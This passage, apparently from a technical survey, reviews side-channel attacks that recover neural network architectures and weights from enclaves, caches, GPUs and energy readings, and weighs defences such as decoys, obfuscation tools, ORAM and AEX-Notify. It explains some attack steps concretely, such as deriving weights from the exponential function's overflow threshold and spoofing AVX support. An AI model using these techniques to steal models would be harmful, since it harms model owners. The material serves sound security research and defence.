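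The results therefore provide little evidence about optimized code, which gives the attacker less exact counts. As with OpenBLAS, a routine that processes filters in groups may reveal only a range for the number of filters.

Simple runtimes are still a realistic choice for an enclave. Full TensorFlow depends on operating system services that SGX does not readily provide. Spielman and colleagues also chose TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers for this reason, and they note that a smaller runtime leaves the company with less code to trust. An owner who wants optimized TensorFlow can run it in an enclave with additional software.

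### How far the attack generalizes

Park and colleagues argue that DLS is a general method because different layers run different functions and hyperparameters affect loops and branches in any library. They expect it to work on other libraries and on recurrent networks, and call it "independent of language or software versions".

Their own instructions contradict the claim about versions. When a library changes, they write, the attacker has to repeat every step that involves manual analysis. There are four such steps:

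1. Decide how far to merge small functions with the functions that call them.
2. Find functions that the classifier confuses, and merge or split their labels.
3. Find the function that marks the boundary between layers.
4. Work out which loops and branches depend on which hyperparameters.

The last step takes the most work, because the attacker has to understand how the library implements each layer. The results can be reused against every victim with the same library and version, and a small update should require less work than a new library. Nobody has shown that a classifier trained on one of the three runtimes works on traces from another, and its set of labels would be wrong for the other runtime. The group's published code works only on Darknet.

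The attacker must also have a copy of the program in the enclave. Spielman and colleagues make a similar assumption and note that SGX does not hide an enclave's code by default. However, a company can take extra measures to hide it. Park and colleagues say SGX can keep an executable file secret and so prevent attacks that reconstruct a network from it. The same measures would make their own attack harder.

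This assumption also limits DLS against compiled networks, which DeepCache targets, because each compiled network has its own code. An attacker who has the executable could decompile it instead of using DLS, and an attacker without it could not prepare the lists of functions and blocks that DLS requires.

#### Small networks

The victim networks were also much smaller than most networks that companies would want to protect. The paper's appendix gives accuracies to many decimal places, and these match fractions of 165 convolutions and 99 fully connected layers. If those are the totals for the 100 Darknet victims (they could also be multiples of the totals), the average victim had fewer than two convolutions.

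The length of the traces also supports this. A Darknet trace contained about 4 million readings on average, while the example convolution needs 58 million multiplications. Even at eight multiplications per instruction, this one layer would take 7.2 million instructions, more than the number of readings in an average trace of an entire victim model.

Larger networks would take much longer to record. If the printed readings are in processor cycles, each step takes about 3 microseconds on the test machine. The VGG convolution from earlier needs 925 million multiplications, so stepping through it one multiplication at a time would take at least 48 minutes. Fifty runs, the number Park and colleagues averaged for each victim, would take 40 hours for this layer alone. Optimized code would use fewer instructions and so take less time to record, but its loops would be harder to interpret.

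#### Other processors and enclaves

The experiments used the same computer for training and the attack. Latencies depend on the processor and its memory, so an attacker with a different machine might have to record new training traces. This matters because the test machine has a desktop processor, while companies now use SGX mainly on servers.

Researchers have also single-stepped AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX, which protect whole virtual machines, and ARM's TrustZone, which is common in phones. Park and colleagues expect DLS to work on all of these because it needs only a trace of latencies. This is plausible for the method as a whole, but they tested it only on SGX. The classifier and the typical latencies would probably need new training data for each platform, even if the runtime stayed the same.

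### A leak in one mathematics library but not another

DLS recovers sizes that affect how much work any runtime does. Spielman and colleagues studied a leak that depends much more on the software. It comes from activation functions that run different code for different input values, and it reveals a network's weights.

Sigmoid and several other activation functions use the exponential function, exp(x). Most software gets this function from a mathematics library, which handles special cases separately to save time. In the library that Intel supplies for SGX, the function exits early if the result would be too large to store, which for 32-bit numbers happens when x exceeds about 88.72. A host that counts instructions with SGX-Step can detect when an input crosses this threshold.

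This is enough to find a hidden weight. Suppose a program multiplies the attacker's input by the weight and calculates the exponential of the result. The attacker tries different inputs and finds that the early exit begins at 3.2164. The weight is therefore 88.72168/3.2164, or about 27.58. A real neuron adds several such products and a bias, so the attacker must collect several thresholds and solve a system of equations.

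Spielman and colleagues tested this on a small network in TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers inside an SGX enclave. Its first layer had 11 inputs and 100 neurons, with 1,200 weights and biases. After about 20 search steps per parameter, the average error was below 1%. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, but their traces reveal some of it. In one trace, the program entered the exponential function 16 times in a row, once for each neuron in a layer.

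They then examined the activation functions in several frameworks, using a debugger and a disassembler to follow each call down to the underlying mathematical routine. The table shows where they found memory accesses that depend on the input.

| Software and standard library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, SGX library, no compiler optimization | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
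| The same, optimized for small size | No leak | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, Linux library (glibc), optimized for small size | No leak | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite, glibc | No leak | Leaks | No leak | No leak |
| TensorFlow on a CPU, glibc | No leak | No leak | No leak | No leak |
| PyTorch, glibc | No leak | Not available | Leaks | No leak if the processor supports AVX |

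The table's entry for the exponential function in TensorFlow may be a mistake. It shows no leak, but according to the accompanying text, TensorFlow calls glibc directly for this function, and Spielman and colleagues describe glibc's version as highly dependent on the input.

The ReLU results show that a compiler setting alone can determine whether the same source code leaks. Without optimization, the compiler turned the comparison with zero into a conditional jump, so positive and negative inputs took different numbers of instructions. With optimization for small code size, it used an instruction that selects the right value without a jump.

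Sigmoid leaks in PyTorch but not in TensorFlow because PyTorch calls the standard library's exponential function, while TensorFlow uses Eigen. Eigen and similar libraries process several numbers with one instruction, which discourages branches because every number in the group has to follow the same path. Spielman and colleagues stress that this protection is an unintended side effect of making the code fast.

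PyTorch's softmax uses SLEEF, a math library that checks whether the processor supports AVX instructions, which handle several numbers at once. Inside an SGX enclave, the program usually has to get this information from the host. The host could falsely report that AVX is missing, and SLEEF would then use a slower version that leaks. The same copy of PyTorch could therefore leak on one server and not on another.

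The leak can also come from the runtime's own code, in which case replacing the mathematics library would not remove it. The sigmoid routine in TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers checks the size of its input and, for some inputs, returns 1 without calling the exponential function. Spielman and colleagues used this check to recover the first layer of another small network.

Developers can remove such leaks without changing the network. Microsoft's *ONNX Runtime* describes PRIVADO, a system that automatically rewrites C or C++ frameworks so that their memory accesses no longer depend on the input. PRIVADO slowed down 11 networks in the Torch framework by an average of 17.18%. It would not necessarily stop DLS, because the number of times a loop repeats can still depend on the size of a layer even if it doesn't depend on the input.

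## Defences from framework changes to hardware (2018–2026)

The owner of a neural network can defend it by changing the framework, the network or the compiled code without anyone else's help. Defences in the operating system or the processor usually depend on the cloud provider or the manufacturer, but they apply to any framework. Researchers have mostly measured the defences that owners can install themselves, and attackers have found ways around some of these.

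### Decoys and extra work in TensorFlow

DeepRecon's attacker can see when TensorFlow's convolution function is called, but not which program called it. Hong and colleagues used this to defend against their own attack. While ResNet50 was running, a second process trained a very small decoy network on the same copy of TensorFlow, so the attacker counted calls from both. ResNet50 alone has 53 convolutions, 49 ReLUs and 16 merges.

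| Decoy | Convolutions counted | ReLUs counted | Merges counted | Total error | Time per inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 48.9 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 17.88 s |
| One convolution | 368.8 | 47.1 | 687.8 | 1,282 | 23.79 s |
| One convolution, one ReLU | 360.0 | 394.0 | 676.0 | 1,612 | 23.85 s |
| Two convolutions, two ReLUs, one merge | 414.6 | 715.1 | 782.3 | 2,211 | 26.26 s |

The decoys made ResNet50 33% to 47% slower and hid only some of its layers. With the first decoy, the ReLU count stayed close to the true value, and no decoy changed the counts of pooling and fully connected layers much. The ReLU count was the most useful for telling the 13 test networks apart, so an attacker with a list of known networks might still have identified ResNet50. Hong and colleagues suggest the owner could keep changing the decoy, but did not test this.

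The first decoy has no branches to merge, yet it added about 670 to the count of detected merges. This supports the earlier suspicion that other steps also call the function DeepRecon uses to detect merges.

A second defence rearranges the network's own work. A ResNet block computes some function f of its input x and adds x to the result. The output of two blocks in a row is therefore

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

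The program can compute the terms as separate paths in a random order, but it has to compute f₁(x) twice. Three blocks expanded this way take seven block computations instead of three. Hong and colleagues did this for the first three of ResNet50's 16 blocks. DeepRecon then counted about 12 extra convolutions and four extra merges, which fits four extra blocks. The total error was only 29, although the network took 24.03 seconds, slightly longer than with the one-convolution decoy.

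Another proposed defence is to insert extra layers whose outputs have the same size as their inputs. These layers can still change the values passing through them, so the owner would have to train the network with them or choose their weights carefully.

Hong and colleagues tested their defences only on TensorFlow 1.9, but they expect the same defences to work in other frameworks. A decoy for PyTorch would have to call the PyTorch functions that the attacker watches. A compiled network has no shared functions for a decoy to call, but a decoy could still disturb other measurements. For example, heavy memory use on the same machine made DeepTheft much less accurate.

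### Changing the network but not its output

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) described a tool that disguises a network while leaving its output the same. The tool combines eight changes, four of which mainly disguise the list of layers. The table shows how much each of these four slows down a single convolution on a GPU.

| Change | What it does | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Divides a convolution into two smaller ones and joins their outputs | 21–27% |
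| Branching into four | The same with four smaller convolutions | 38–49% |
| Selective fusion | Runs the normalization and ReLU as separate kernels instead of merging them into the convolution | 14–15% |
| Deepening | Adds a convolution that copies its input | 39–89% |
| Skipping | Adds a convolution with all-zero weights, whose output is added to the original | 70–130% |

The extra convolution in deepening comes after a ReLU and is followed by another. This works with ReLU but not with sigmoid, because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once.

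The other four changes disguise sizes. The tool can duplicate some channels and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, surround the filters with zeros, add zeros to a layer's output, or change how the compiled code divides the work into blocks.

The tool chooses a combination with a genetic algorithm, which tests many combinations and varies the best ones over several rounds. The owner sets a limit on the extra running time. The tool scores each combination by how badly a simulated attacker does. This attacker uses recurrent networks like DeepSniffer's and exact measurements from NVIDIA's profiler.

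For ResNet-18, the tool raised the layer error rate (measured as for DeepSniffer) to 2.44, which corresponds to an edit distance of 44, and increased running time by 2%. The rate can exceed 1 because the recovered list can be much longer than the true one. An empty list would score exactly 1, but a list with every original layer in the right order and many extra ones could score worse, even though it contains far more information.

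The test also favours the defence, because Li and colleagues measured the result with the same predictors that the tool used to choose its changes. They trained those predictors on networks with ordinary fusion, and a predictor trained on disguised networks might do much better. Selective fusion could even help such a predictor, because a ReLU that runs separately reads its input from memory, and DeepSniffer uses such reads to find layer sizes.

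### Learning to reverse the disguise

Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroUnlock*, trained an attacker on disguised networks. The attacker has a copy of the obfuscation tool, which is public, and does the following:

1. Generate random networks and disguise them with the tool.
2. Record traces of the disguised networks and extract their layers as DeepSniffer does.
3. Train a translation model, of the kind once common for human languages, to turn each disguised list into the original one.

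On 200 random test networks, this cut the layer error rate from 0.62 to 0.20. On four published networks, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.31. These tests assume the attacker has already recovered every layer's size correctly.

In the same study, NeurObfuscator made the published networks 37% slower on average, far more than the 2% that Li and colleagues report for ResNet-18. The studies used different networks and GPUs, and the owner's time limit also affects the slowdown, so the 2% figure may not apply to other networks.

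Ahmadi and colleagues also used the recovered architecture of VGG-11 to make altered images intended to fool the original network. These images succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 0.3% for images made with the disguised architecture. But images made with ResNet-34, a public network, succeeded 88% of the time. In this case, an attacker who only wanted to fool the network did not need the side channel, so disguising the architecture would not have protected the owner against this attack.

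Ahmadi and colleagues' own defence, ReDLock, changes the network at random so that an attacker has no fixed rule to learn. For each layer, it decides by coin flip whether to apply each of branching, skipping and deepening. It makes 20 versions and keeps the one that causes the attacker the most errors. With ReDLock, NeuroUnlock's error rate on random networks was 0.6, but the published networks took about twice as long to run. Ahmadi and colleagues write that a safe rate should be close to 1 or higher, which ReDLock did not reach.

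*DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's next defence, which is designed to make all the layers look alike. It measures each layer's running time and memory traffic, then searches for changes that reduce the standard deviation of these values. Suppose three layers take 2, 4 and 12 units of time, which gives a standard deviation of 4.3. Splitting the longest into three layers of 4 units each reduces it to 0.8. This leaves the attacker with less information for telling the layers apart.

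DNN-Alias raised the error rate to 2 against the ordinary attack and 1.1 against NeuroUnlock, while making networks about 1.4 times slower. Ahmadi and colleagues say it works on any hardware because it needs no advance measurements of the hardware. However, it measures the network while choosing the changes, and all the experiments used one model of GPU. Layers that take equal time on that GPU could take different times on another, so the owner might have to repeat the search.

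### Stealing the disguised architecture

An attacker may not need the original architecture, because a disguised one can be just as valuable, as Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) point out in *ObfuNAS*. In their example, the original network has 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. An attacker who stole a disguised architecture, chosen only for its difference from the original, and trained it from scratch could reach 93.02%.

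In the NeuroUnlock experiments, however, NeurObfuscator's obfuscated version of VGG-11 was still near 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 training epochs, no better than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues disguise a network as one that is hard to train. Their tool adds layers, widens layers and adds connections without changing the network's behaviour, then chooses the version that would give an attacker the lowest accuracy within a limit on extra arithmetic. In the best results, the owner's network needed 14% more arithmetic and the attacker lost up to 2.6% in accuracy, which an attacker might well accept.

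Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker recovers the disguised architecture perfectly, so the defence does not depend on which side channel the attacker uses. They also say it works in any execution environment because it changes only the network. A model file can carry the extra layers to another framework, but that framework may not run them as intended. An optimizer could delete a layer whose weights are all zero. Software that skips multiplications by zero would run such a layer unusually fast, which could reveal the disguise.

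### Compilers that vary their code

Tuning a network with TVM, the defence that Mindgard proposes, helps only if the tuned code differs from the code that the attacker trained on. Li and colleagues tuned one convolution for a GPU three times, letting TVM test up to 200, 400 and 800 versions of the loops, and it chose the same version each time. An attacker with the same compiler and GPU could therefore probably reproduce the victim's code.

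Li and colleagues produced more variants by changing the block sizes after tuning. For example, where TVM had split a dimension of 128 into factors of 4, 8 and 4, they used 1, 8 and 16. The convolution gives the same result but uses the caches differently. In 100 random trials, some changes greatly increased the attacker's errors in estimating layer sizes while adding about 1% to the running time. Others made the code much slower.

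Combining this with the other size changes made a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels look like one with 207 and 93. The two relative errors add up to

(207 − 64)/64 + (128 − 93)/128 = 2.51

with an extra running time of 2% for that layer. The attacker had not trained on the altered block sizes. These results suggest that part of what the attacker learns about layer sizes is specific to one compiler's habits, because the same calculation misled the attacker once its blocks had changed.

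### Operators that hide their size

PRIVADO removes branches that depend on secret values, but this does not hide how often a loop repeats. Park and colleagues add that such rewriting offers little protection against their attack on enclaves, which uses long series of instruction latencies, not just individual branches.

To hide a layer's size completely, a library would have to do the same amount of computation for every layer. For the convolution with 128 input and 256 output channels, padding both channel counts to 512 would increase the number of multiplications eightfold, from about 58 million to 462 million. The increase would be even greater for a network with many small layers.

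*Oblivious RAM* (ORAM) hides which memory locations a program uses. Liu and colleagues simulated one version, PathORAM, on compiled networks. PathORAM arranges cache sets in a tree and, whenever the program needs one, accesses every set on a path from the root to a leaf, so an observer can't tell which access was the real one. This stopped their cache attack in the simulation, but it required at least six times as many cache accesses. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which ORAM made programs about ten times slower.

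ORAM could protect the output of any framework, but it does not hide how long a layer takes to run. A larger layer needs more memory accesses, so an attacker who measures time or energy could still learn something about its size unless the program also adds extra work to smaller layers.

Liu and colleagues propose a lower-overhead alternative for compiled networks, but they did not measure its effect. Extra code in each computationally demanding part of the program would access the cache sets that the network does not use. The attacker would then see activity in every cache set, as in the level-1 cache traces of some Glow programs. The owner could add this code to a finished executable without having its source code.

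Those Glow programs also show how this defence could fail, because they still leaked information through the last-level cache. Code that fills only the level-1 cache would probably not stop that leak, and the attacker might still be able to count the repeats. An owner would need to protect both caches and disguise the timing of the repeats.

### Separating tenants

Most cloud providers had turned off page merging by 2020, according to Yan and colleagues. This does not protect users who share an operating system, because they normally also share installed libraries. A model owner on such a system can keep a private copy of the framework, but this only helps if the system does not merge identical pages.

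Neither measure stops Prime+Probe. *Cache partitioning* does, by giving each tenant a separate part of the cache. In one form, page colouring, the operating system places tenants' data so that it goes into different cache sets. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such features had not spread widely or remained optional because they slow programs down. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that customers still could not easily apply partitioning themselves, since it requires changes to the system or the hardware. They said the same of adding noise to cache timings and of scheduling programs so that attackers get fewer chances to observe the victim.

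Partitioning would work equally well for PyTorch, TensorFlow and compiled programs because it operates below all of them. None of these studies measured how much it would slow down a neural network. The slowdown could be considerable, since fast libraries choose block sizes that fit the cache, and a tenant with a smaller share of the cache might need smaller blocks.

### Restricting measurements

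Linux lets only administrators see the processor's energy readings, but this restriction had a gap in containers. It also does not protect an enclave, where the attacker is the administrator. The processor updates that Park and colleagues describe blur the readings, but only when SGX is enabled.

DeepTheft worked almost as well when retrained on readings of the processor's frequency instead of its energy use, so a provider has to restrict programs' access to both.

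Li and colleagues consider a cloud customer without special privileges who regains access to the GPU profiler by downgrading the driver. A provider that relies on the driver to restrict access must therefore also stop customers from replacing it.

These restrictions do not stop an attacker with a physical probe. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that edge devices are often physically accessible and have little protection against tampering.

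### Stopping single-stepping

Several early defences against single-stepping tried to detect suspicious interrupts from inside the enclave. Some used Intel's TSX feature, which cancels a whole group of instructions if an interrupt arrives while they are running, so the program can then check whether it is under attack. Another, Hyperrace, counts how often the enclave resumes and compares the count with a trusted clock. Park and colleagues say these methods are slow and can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and that few systems use TSX.

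AEX-Notify tries to prevent the host from stopping an enclave program after exactly one instruction. After an interrupt, a trusted routine inside the enclave prepares the memory pages that the program will need next, which makes such precise stepping harder. The defence needs both this routine and a new processor instruction.

As of early 2026, Intel's SGX development kit included the routine from version 2.22. Park and colleagues list seven other enclave frameworks that did not yet support it, including Gramine, Occlum and Open Enclave. Writing a routine for one of them requires expert knowledge of SGX. An owner with a suitable processor could therefore still lack the protection.

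Park and colleagues recommend AEX-Notify, but they did not run their attack against it. It is still an open question whether the interrupt counts that AEX-NStep can still obtain are precise enough to recover an architecture.

### Tests on more than one framework

Of the defences covered here, only enclaves have separate published results for several runtimes. Park and colleagues attacked three runtimes in an enclave without AEX-Notify, and the enclave did not adequately protect any of them.

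The evidence for the owner-side defences is much narrower. Hong and colleagues used one version of TensorFlow for their decoys. NeurObfuscator, ReDLock and DNN-Alias all generate code with TVM and run it on NVIDIA GPUs. Li and colleagues tested two GPU models but used a different set of networks on each, so their results do not show how well one disguised network performs on both. They suggest the same methods could work on CPUs and other hardware, but did not test this.

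Liu and colleagues attacked programs compiled with TVM and Glow. They report that PathORAM protected compiled networks when they repeated the experiment, but do not give separate results for the two compilers. Park and colleagues say that existing methods of disguising networks were not designed for enclaves or single-stepping, and that using them there would require building a specialized inference framework.
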